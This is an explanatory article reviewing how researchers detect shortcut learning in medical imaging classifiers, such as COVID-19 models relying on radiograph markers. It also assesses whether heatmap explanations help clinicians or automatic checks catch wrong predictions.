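*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026, preprint) describes this as a pneumonia model that based its predictions on the markers. The original evidence was less direct, because the heatmaps that highlighted the markers came from a network trained to identify the hospital. They showed that a marker can reveal the hospital. The pneumonia networks' poorer results at other hospitals suggested that they used clues of this kind, but didn't show which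 ones.

### COVID-19 classifiers at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive radiographs from one source and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. Researchers call this situation worst-case confounding. A classifier can succeed in it by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease.

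DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated classifiers built in this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint that led to a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that developers had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models. The team therefore trained its own versions, so the results describe replicas of the developers' models.

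The audit used two training sets. One imitated the usual practice, with the NIH collection as its negatives and 408 positive radiographs from websites and figures in scientific papers. The other was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. It had 96,270 negative radiographs from one hospital and 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection that covered several hospitals.

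DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.99 for both kinds of classifier on held-out radiographs from the same sources as the training data. When they tested each kind on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost about half and 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively. A 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School describes the loss as a halving of accuracy, which would be a different and larger drop.

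Poor results elsewhere can have other causes, and the team checked three. Simpler networks, which some researchers had expected to learn fewer shortcuts, had the same problem. So did networks trained to detect only COVID-19, rather than COVID-19 and 14 other findings. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Radiographs in scientific papers tend to show obvious signs, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

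### What the heatmaps and generated images suggested

To find out what the classifiers were using, DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-negative training radiographs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear. They also often highlighted the left-right markers, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Other maps highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. The map for one positive radiograph highlighted only the diaphragm.

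The researchers chose this method partly because it has been proved to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The proofs guarantee that a pixel that never affects the output gets zero, but Bilodeau and colleagues later showed that one cannot reliably tell from such a map how the output would respond to a particular change. Janizek says in the Allen School article that a classifier may seem to behave well on a handful of radiographs, and that the problems became clear only after the researchers had looked at maps for many.

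The team also trained cycle-consistent GANs to turn negative radiographs into positive ones and back. When adding COVID-19, the generator made both lungs more opaque, a sign radiologists look for. It also added or removed markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders, probably because the two sources positioned patients differently.

The GANs learned from the radiographs without using the classifiers, so these changes reflect differences between the sources. To connect the changes to the classifiers, the researchers ran the classifiers on the generated images, and the classifiers reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. They conclude that the GANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used. The result shows only that all the changes together were enough to reverse the diagnosis. The changes to the lungs, the markers or the borders might each have been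 enough alone, or might have contributed nothing.

### Swapping the markers and moving the shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues tested suspected shortcuts by changing one at a time. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. They also moved the shoulders of a negative radiograph into its top corners, because shoulders tended to reach the top of the image in positive radiographs but appeared slightly lower in negative ones. For comparison, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The scores below come from their paper, and applying the sigmoid function to them gives the probabilities.

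| Edit | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive radiograph gets the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.988 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative radiograph gets the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.498 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative radiograph's shoulders move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 4 of 1,000 |

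A marker alone raised one patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from almost zero to about 0.5. No one could have predicted the size of this effect from the heatmap. In the other two examples, the edits also changed the score far more than nearly all the random patches did, but the diagnosis would have stayed the same at a threshold of 0.5. The edits show that the classifier used the markers and the position of the shoulders. Because they were made to individual radiographs, they don't show how much its overall performance depended on either.

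The heatmaps played a useful but limited part in this audit. The drop in AUROC revealed a problem without identifying it. The heatmaps then highlighted the markers and shoulders, which are visible and have a definite location in the image, and the edits confirmed that the classifier responded to them.

Testing at another hospital could not have replaced the edits, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also performed well on outside data. The difference in patient positioning also existed in both datasets. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a classifier that recognises sex keeps some of its advantage. Part of the remaining AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts. The researchers' conclusion that only a minority of the classifiers'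 performance came from signs of the disease is plausible, but they inferred that share instead of measuring it.

### Shortcuts without a particular location

Heatmaps do little to reveal differences that affect the whole image, such as sharpness or colour. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for such differences without heatmaps. A "detective" is a network trained to detect one property, such as sharpness. If its AUROC for separating COVID-positive from COVID-negative radiographs in a dataset is clearly different from 0.5, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut.

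In COVIDx, an early public collection, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem. This test examines the data instead of a diagnostic classifier, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a given classifier uses it. Blurring the scans and running the classifier again would test that directly.

In a 2023 audit published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, DeGrave and colleagues used generated images to look for image-wide features that affect the predictions of skin-cancer classifiers. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For each classifier, a generative model altered photographs so that the prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences.

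Some differences, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion, were medically sensible, but others, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, were not. A heatmap might have highlighted the surrounding skin, but it could not have shown that the photograph had become redder. A dermatologist can describe that change by comparing two photographs, though only if the generator can draw it and a person can see it. Several features may change at once, but changing only the colour balance and running the classifier again isolates its effect.

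### Adding a disease and watching the other predictions

A classifier can also use one disease as a shortcut for another. Seriously ill patients often have several findings at once, so a classifier that predicts many findings may raise all of its scores when it detects any one of them. Cooke, Jung and colleagues tested for this in the preprint *RoentMod* (2025) by editing radiographs. Their tool takes a real radiograph and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and generates a version that shows the finding but otherwise keeps the patient's anatomy.

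A radiologist and a radiology resident each checked 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six findings, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of the images. Emphysema and lung nodules were present in only 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them. They acknowledge that the realism figure may be too high because the readers saw no unedited radiographs for comparison.

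The researchers then added one finding at a time to radiographs with no reported disease, and ran four existing models on the original and edited images. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. The effects were largest in ElixrB, a large general-purpose model for chest radiographs, whose predictions of pneumonia and pulmonary edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another general-purpose model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its predictions for all findings by 20 to 58 points.

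Some of these increases may have been correct, because the tool also added enlarged hearts and edema when the prompt didn't ask for them. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show edema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for most other prompts. Suppose 40% of the edits that add a lung mass also enlarge the heart. A perfect classifier that gives an enlarged heart a probability of 0.90 and a normal heart 0.05 would then raise its average from 0.05 to 0.39 without any shortcut. The increases for an enlarged heart and for edema are therefore weak evidence of shortcuts. Increases for findings that the tool rarely adds by accident are more convincing, although the edits may also contain changes too subtle for the readers to notice.

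Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on both real and edited radiographs. In internal tests, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real radiographs. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings. This supports the view that the real-only model had used other diseases as shortcuts. But each edited image was meant to show only one disease, and the new classifier tended to underestimate a finding when another was present. It may have learned to treat one disease as evidence against another.

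This audit did not use heatmaps. Neither did Oakden-Rayner and colleagues when they compared pneumothorax predictions in patients with and without a chest drain. In both studies, the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut.

### Comparing heatmaps with those of a model that predicts sex

Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain MRI, although doctors generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. If sex is associated with the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier may use those features, and nobody would recognise the shortcut on a heatmap. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, a preprint, try to detect this by comparing the heatmaps of three models. Their method, called OSCAR, works as follows:

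1. Take the disease classifier under audit. Train a second disease classifier on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women, and a third model to predict sex.
2. Compute heatmaps from all three models for the same test scans.
3. Divide each map into regions and rank the regions by their average importance.
4. Combine the rankings across all the scans, for example by taking each region's median rank, to get one ranking for each model.
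5. Measure how well the audited classifier's ranking agrees with the sex model's, after removing the agreement that the balanced classifier explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Let r_AS be the correlation between the audited classifier and the sex model, r_AB the correlation between the audited and balanced classifiers, and r_SB the correlation between the sex model and the balanced classifier. The partial correlation is

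(r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Removing the balanced classifier's share matters because the brain regions that differ between the sexes may also be the ones affected by the disease. Suppose r_SB is 0.5. A classifier with r_AS = 0.5 and r_AB = 0.9 has a partial correlation of only 0.13, so most of its resemblance to the sex model would be expected in a sound classifier. If r_AS is 0.7 and r_AB is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.58, which suggests a shortcut.

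Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest radiographs with and without pleural effusion, and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They report that the correlations were stable when they retrained the models and changed with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data. Weakening the regions that OSCAR identified also reduced the gap in performance for the worst-served group. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. For example, a model that predicts sex may respond to breast tissue over the lower lungs, where a disease classifier responds to fluid.

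An auditor also has to tell OSCAR which attribute to examine, and its combined ranking can hide a shortcut that affects only some scans. A follow-up preprint, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), therefore compares the maps for each image separately and groups images with similar patterns. Some groups had higher error rates than others, so an auditor can examine those groups first. The auditor still has to interpret the highlighted regions, because a region that both models rank unusually low also counts as agreement.

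Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups heatmaps without requiring a named attribute, and a person then inspects the groups for signs of a shortcut. In tests by Delzer and Bender, it worked poorly with complex features and when very few images lacked the shortcut. The second weakness is serious because a classifier is most likely to learn a shortcut when exceptions are rare.

### Attention heads and internal features

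Some researchers look for shortcuts inside the network. In the preprint *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer, each of which produces its own attention weights. One head stood out because it often gave high weight to text in the corner of a radiograph. In 123 of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection, it gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic texture, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

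The transformer had learned from everyday photographs, not radiographs, so the head could not have learned a link between the text and a disease. To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a classifier that another developer had trained further on chest radiographs. The predicted class changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had concentrated on the corner and for 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three suspect heads together, the predicted class changed for 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either experiment.

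Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the shortcut in many heads, so ordinary tests of its output cannot detect it. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the classifier barely uses the text. The experiment with the replaced corner measured attention, which can change without changing the diagnosis. Running the diagnostic classifier with and without the text, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, would help decide between the two explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also suggest that further training may entrench the behaviour, but the number of affected images rose only from 123 to 125.

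A sparse autoencoder is another tool for searching inside a network. It breaks the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In the preprint *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used one to identify spurious features automatically in a CheXpert experiment where a shortcut was linked to the label. They then penalised the classifier during training for relying on those features, and report that accuracy in the worst-performing group reached its ceiling.

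## Whether heatmaps help clinicians and monitoring systems catch errors

Hospitals display heatmaps beside predictions partly in the hope that a radiologist will notice when a classifier has used the wrong part of a scan. A monitoring program could run a similar check automatically and send doubtful predictions to a person. Both uses work only if the heatmaps for wrong predictions differ recognisably from those for correct ones.

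Chapagai and colleagues tested the automatic check on the two classifiers they had trained on NIH radiographs, the DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer. The 25,554 test radiographs came from the NIH's own hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier decided whether each of 12 findings (eight at Stanford) was present in each radiograph, making 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending on the site and the classifier.

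### A score for maps that stay in the chest

A separate program outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph. The researchers drew a slightly larger region around them and calculated what they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's importance inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half the image and holds 80% of the importance, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an E of 1, and a map entirely inside this region has an E of 2. Dividing by the region's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Radiologists' outlines of disease lay almost entirely inside the region, so a map that marks the disease should have a high E.

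Unlike the hit rate, enrichment doesn't require anyone to mark the disease first, so a hospital could calculate it for every new patient. Enrichment can reveal that a classifier relies on printed text in a corner of the image, but not that it relies on a chest drain, because a drain lies inside the chest.

The maps did worse on the stricter test of localization. On 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

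Almost all the DenseNet's maps passed the lenient test, whether the flag was correct or wrong. The median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. A rule that rejected flags with maps outside the chest would therefore have rejected almost none of them.

### Adding the map to the classifier's confidence

Low confidence is a simpler warning sign already available to a monitoring program. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence by the margin. This is the distance between the classifier's output and its decision threshold after both are converted to the scale of class scores. An output of 0.91 has a margin of 2.31 if the threshold is 0.5, and about 0.9 if the threshold is 0.8. They also ran each radiograph and its mirror image through the classifier and checked how closely the two outputs agreed.

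To compare these warning signs, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is an AUROC for detecting errors instead of disease, and 0.5 again means guessing. They then combined the margin and the mirror agreement in a logistic regression, with and without enrichment. They fitted both versions on half of the NIH test patients and tested them on the other half and on data from the other hospitals.

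| Classifier and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and mirror agreement | The same with enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
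| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Adding enrichment made almost no difference in most rows and clearly worsened the result in one. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either classifier at any site. Low confidence was a modest but consistent sign that a flag was wrong. Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags by 6 to 14 percentage points.

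The DenseNet's class score is computed directly from its class activation map, so a confident false positive needs strong evidence somewhere on the map. When a skin fold causes the false positive, that evidence lies over the lung, where evidence of a real pneumothorax would also lie. Enrichment measures where the evidence lies. Among flags, it was nearly unrelated to the margin, so it added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

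### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

The harm occurred with the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar margins and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often correct, but the detector still used the NIH weight and lowered their scores. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so Grad-CAM alone was not the cause.

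Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for pleural thickening has 1.6, so that within either finding the map says nothing about errors. Each hospital has 100 flags of each kind:

| | Enlarged heart: correct flags | Pleural thickening: correct flags | AUROC of enrichment for detecting errors |
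|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30 | 40 | 0.45 |
| Second hospital | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Enrichment looks slightly misleading at the first hospital and useful at the second, although it only distinguishes the two findings. The real data fit this pattern when the researchers examined each finding at each site separately, using only groups with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For the DenseNet, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 groups and the margin in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 groups and the margin in 18. Differences in label quality and in how the hospitals took the radiographs may also have contributed.

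When the researchers refitted the regression with labels from Hanoi, enrichment got a positive weight. The AUROC rose by only 0.009, with an interval that included zero. So the wrong weight explains the harm, but correcting it did not make the maps useful for detecting wrong flags.

### Missed findings and other kinds of map check

The maps were more informative about findings that the classifier missed. The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated in the chest when it missed a finding than when the finding was absent. Enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, so reversing the score would give 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the classifier found real evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. Near misses also have a small margin, and the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.842.

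Still, in an exploratory analysis, enrichment after local refitting raised the AUROC for missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the DenseNet. The refitted weights were strongly negative, unlike those at NIH, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to find them. The researchers would rather use such cases to adjust the decision thresholds. That seems right, given that the DenseNet's old threshold for edema missed nearly every case at Stanford.

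The study tested only one way of summarising a map. Other measures might work better as a warning sign, such as the disagreement between heatmap methods, which was large, or a stricter measure of position. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined four programs that classify bowel polyps from endoscopy images, and all four were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp.

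The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Every image in the polyp task contains a polyp, and the program classifies its type, so the doctor can see which area the map should highlight. When a program falsely flags a pneumothorax, there is no true location to compare with the map. The association also doesn't show that polyp heatmaps add information beyond the program's confidence, which was the test the chest maps failed.

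### Clinicians given a biased classifier

A person might notice something in a map that a single number doesn't show. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest radiographs. For each patient, the participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

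Each participant first diagnosed two patients without help, and then six with predictions from an AI model. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

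| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They might have helped a little or done slight harm, but the interval excludes a full recovery and gives no sign that they made the biased advice much more persuasive.

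Wrong flags usually had plausible maps in the automatic test, but some of the maps in this experiment showed signs of the error. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article about the study, describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density. In the article's example, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map clearly marked areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Even when a faithful map exposes a shortcut, the user still has to recognise the highlighted area as irrelevant and be willing to overrule the prediction.

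Radiologists might do this better than the participants, who were generalists, and they might also check for different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes interviews with users of a program that grades how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so find local errors, but it did not let them check how the program had derived a stage from the lesions. A heatmap has the same limit when the classifier picks out the right place but misclassifies what is there.

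### How accuracy can rise without better error detection

Several studies report that clinicians are more accurate when they see explanations, but this may be because they follow the AI's advice more often, not because they catch more of its errors.

Suppose explanations raise doctors' accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lower it by 10 points when the advice is wrong. If the advice is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. With these effects, explanations improve overall accuracy only if the advice is right more than two thirds of the time. The flags were right less often than that at all three sites Chapagai and colleagues studied. A reader study should therefore report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

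*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearer benefits. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs, one group with only an AI's output and another with explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. If the detection rate is the sensitivity, specificity rose from about 68% to 77%. The radiologists with explanations may have rejected more of the AI's false flags, which would mean they caught its errors, or they may have trusted it more when it correctly reported no lesion. The overall figures are not enough to tell which.

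In an online experiment in 2022, 220 US doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with correct or incorrect advice from an invented AI system. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison. With correct advice, the doctors who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of readings, compared with 85.3% for the others. The gap was widest for a rib fracture (64% against 46%), which is easy to overlook unless something points to it. With incorrect advice, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

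The doctors also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. That could lead them to accept more wrong advice, though the experiment had too few wrong suggestions to establish this. Every doctor saw some kind of explanation, so the results don't show whether a box is better than no explanation. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, and real heatmaps are often placed much less accurately.

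### Dermatologists and melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, first with a classifier's predictions and later with explanations too. The explanations contained much more than an ordinary heatmap. They marked a region and named the feature it contained, using characteristics that dermatologists already look for and that the classifier had learned from dermatologists' annotations.

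The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an additional correctly classified image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Everyone saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. A control group that read the images twice without explanations would have shown how much. Chanda and colleagues think the effect of repetition is small because doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen.

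The 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker made 400 diagnoses in each phase. Their agreement with the classifier rose from 342 cases to 355, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about 9 more correct diagnoses. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these published counts imply that the dermatologists agreed with about 11 more correct predictions and 2 more wrong ones, assuming the classifier's predictions were the same in both phases. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by increasing agreement with correct predictions, but the group was small and its overall gain was not statistically significant.

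The eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined an image more closely when they disagreed with the classifier. Without explanations, they fixed their gaze on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction has no disagreement to prompt this closer look.

### Weak designs and crowded reviews

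Some of the largest claimed benefits come from studies that cannot isolate the heatmap's effect. According to *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. The radiologists read all 912 images first without the heatmaps and then with them. They might have been faster and caught a few mistakes the second time because they had already seen the images. If they had no access to the AI in the first round, they also learned what it had found only when they saw the heatmaps.

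*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions. It classed 23 as positive and four as showing no significant change. These counts are hard to interpret because few of the studies had a low risk of bias, and a positive result may be due to the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. In one of the studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included SmoothGrad maps, but the maps gave no significant improvement over the prediction alone.

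### Trust is a different outcome

Explanations affect clinicians' trust more consistently than they affect accuracy. In the same review, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), found the same in four of seven imaging studies. But more trust helps only when the prediction is correct. The radiologists Cohen's group tested became slightly more confident in correct predictions but no more suspicious of wrong ones.

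Interviews suggest why heatmaps raise confidence. One radiologist quoted in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said that the heatmap boosts his confidence because he can see what the AI saw. Another was mainly interested in the heatmap and cared only a little about the AI's confidence level. The first radiologist assumes that the heatmap is completely faithful to the model, as did doctors observed by Jin's group. For catching wrong flags on chest radiographs, the evidence favours prioritising the confidence level over the heatmap.

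*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier experiment by Chanda's group, tested whether clinicians trust a classifier more when its reasons match their own. For each lesion, the researchers compared the features the clinician chose with those the classifier named. They measured the overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a clinician chose three features, the classifier named two, and one was on both lists, the overlap was 2/5 = 0.4.

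In the 871 cases where the clinician and the classifier reached the same diagnosis, the overlap between their reasons had a correlation of only 0.087 with the clinician's trust. This was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The explanations increased trust and confidence overall, but did not significantly improve accuracy over plain predictions. Most of the extra trust must therefore have come from something other than shared reasons.

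### The argument about false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations computed after training can give false reassurance about individual patients. They preferred to rely on rigorous validation of the classifier and warned against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

Evidence that maps are useful across many scans does not answer the argument, which is about individual decisions. DeGrave's group found suspicious markers by examining many maps and then confirmed the shortcut by editing scans. A radiologist with one patient and one map cannot do either. The map marks a place, but the radiologist has to guess what the classifier detected there and may be tempted to assume it was what a radiologist would have seen.

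The study by Chapagai and colleagues shows that a radiologist has little reason to feel much surer of a finding because its heatmap lies neatly over the chest. In Hanoi, where selecting a subset of flags improved accuracy most, 43% of all the DenseNet's flags were right. This rose to 50% among the half with the most concentrated maps and 58% among the half with the largest margins. At NIH, selecting the flags with the most concentrated maps slightly lowered the share that were right, from 36% to 35%.

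The experiment with biased predictions supports part of the argument, because the explanations did not protect clinicians from a bad model. But it also suggests that hospitals would gain little by removing the explanations, since clinicians did at least as badly when they saw the biased predictions alone. The harm came from the predictions, and validating the model at the hospital where it would be used could have exposed the bias before any clinician saw it, provided the test patients included those for whom the model was wrong.

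The strongest evidence against the argument is the experiment in which radiologists with explanations raised fewer false alarms. If other studies confirm that result and show that it holds when the AI is wrong, then some explanations do help with individual patients. The kind of explanation would also matter, because a doctor can check the image for a named feature, such as a type of pigment pattern, but a red patch alone doesn't identify what is there.

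### What guidelines ask for

The FUTURE-AI guideline, an international consensus statement published in the *BMJ* in 2025, makes explainability one of its six principles for trustworthy AI in health care. Jabbour and colleagues note that recent regulatory guidance called for explanations as a way to reduce the harm from a model's errors, although nobody had established that this works. Their experiment found that explanations gave no significant protection against those errors.

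A developer can easily satisfy a general request for explanations by adding a Grad-CAM overlay, but showing that the overlay helps users catch errors requires an experiment that includes wrong predictions and a comparison group that sees no heatmaps. Such evidence is scarce. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, most of which used explanations, and found only one that evaluated those explanations from the clinicians' point of view.
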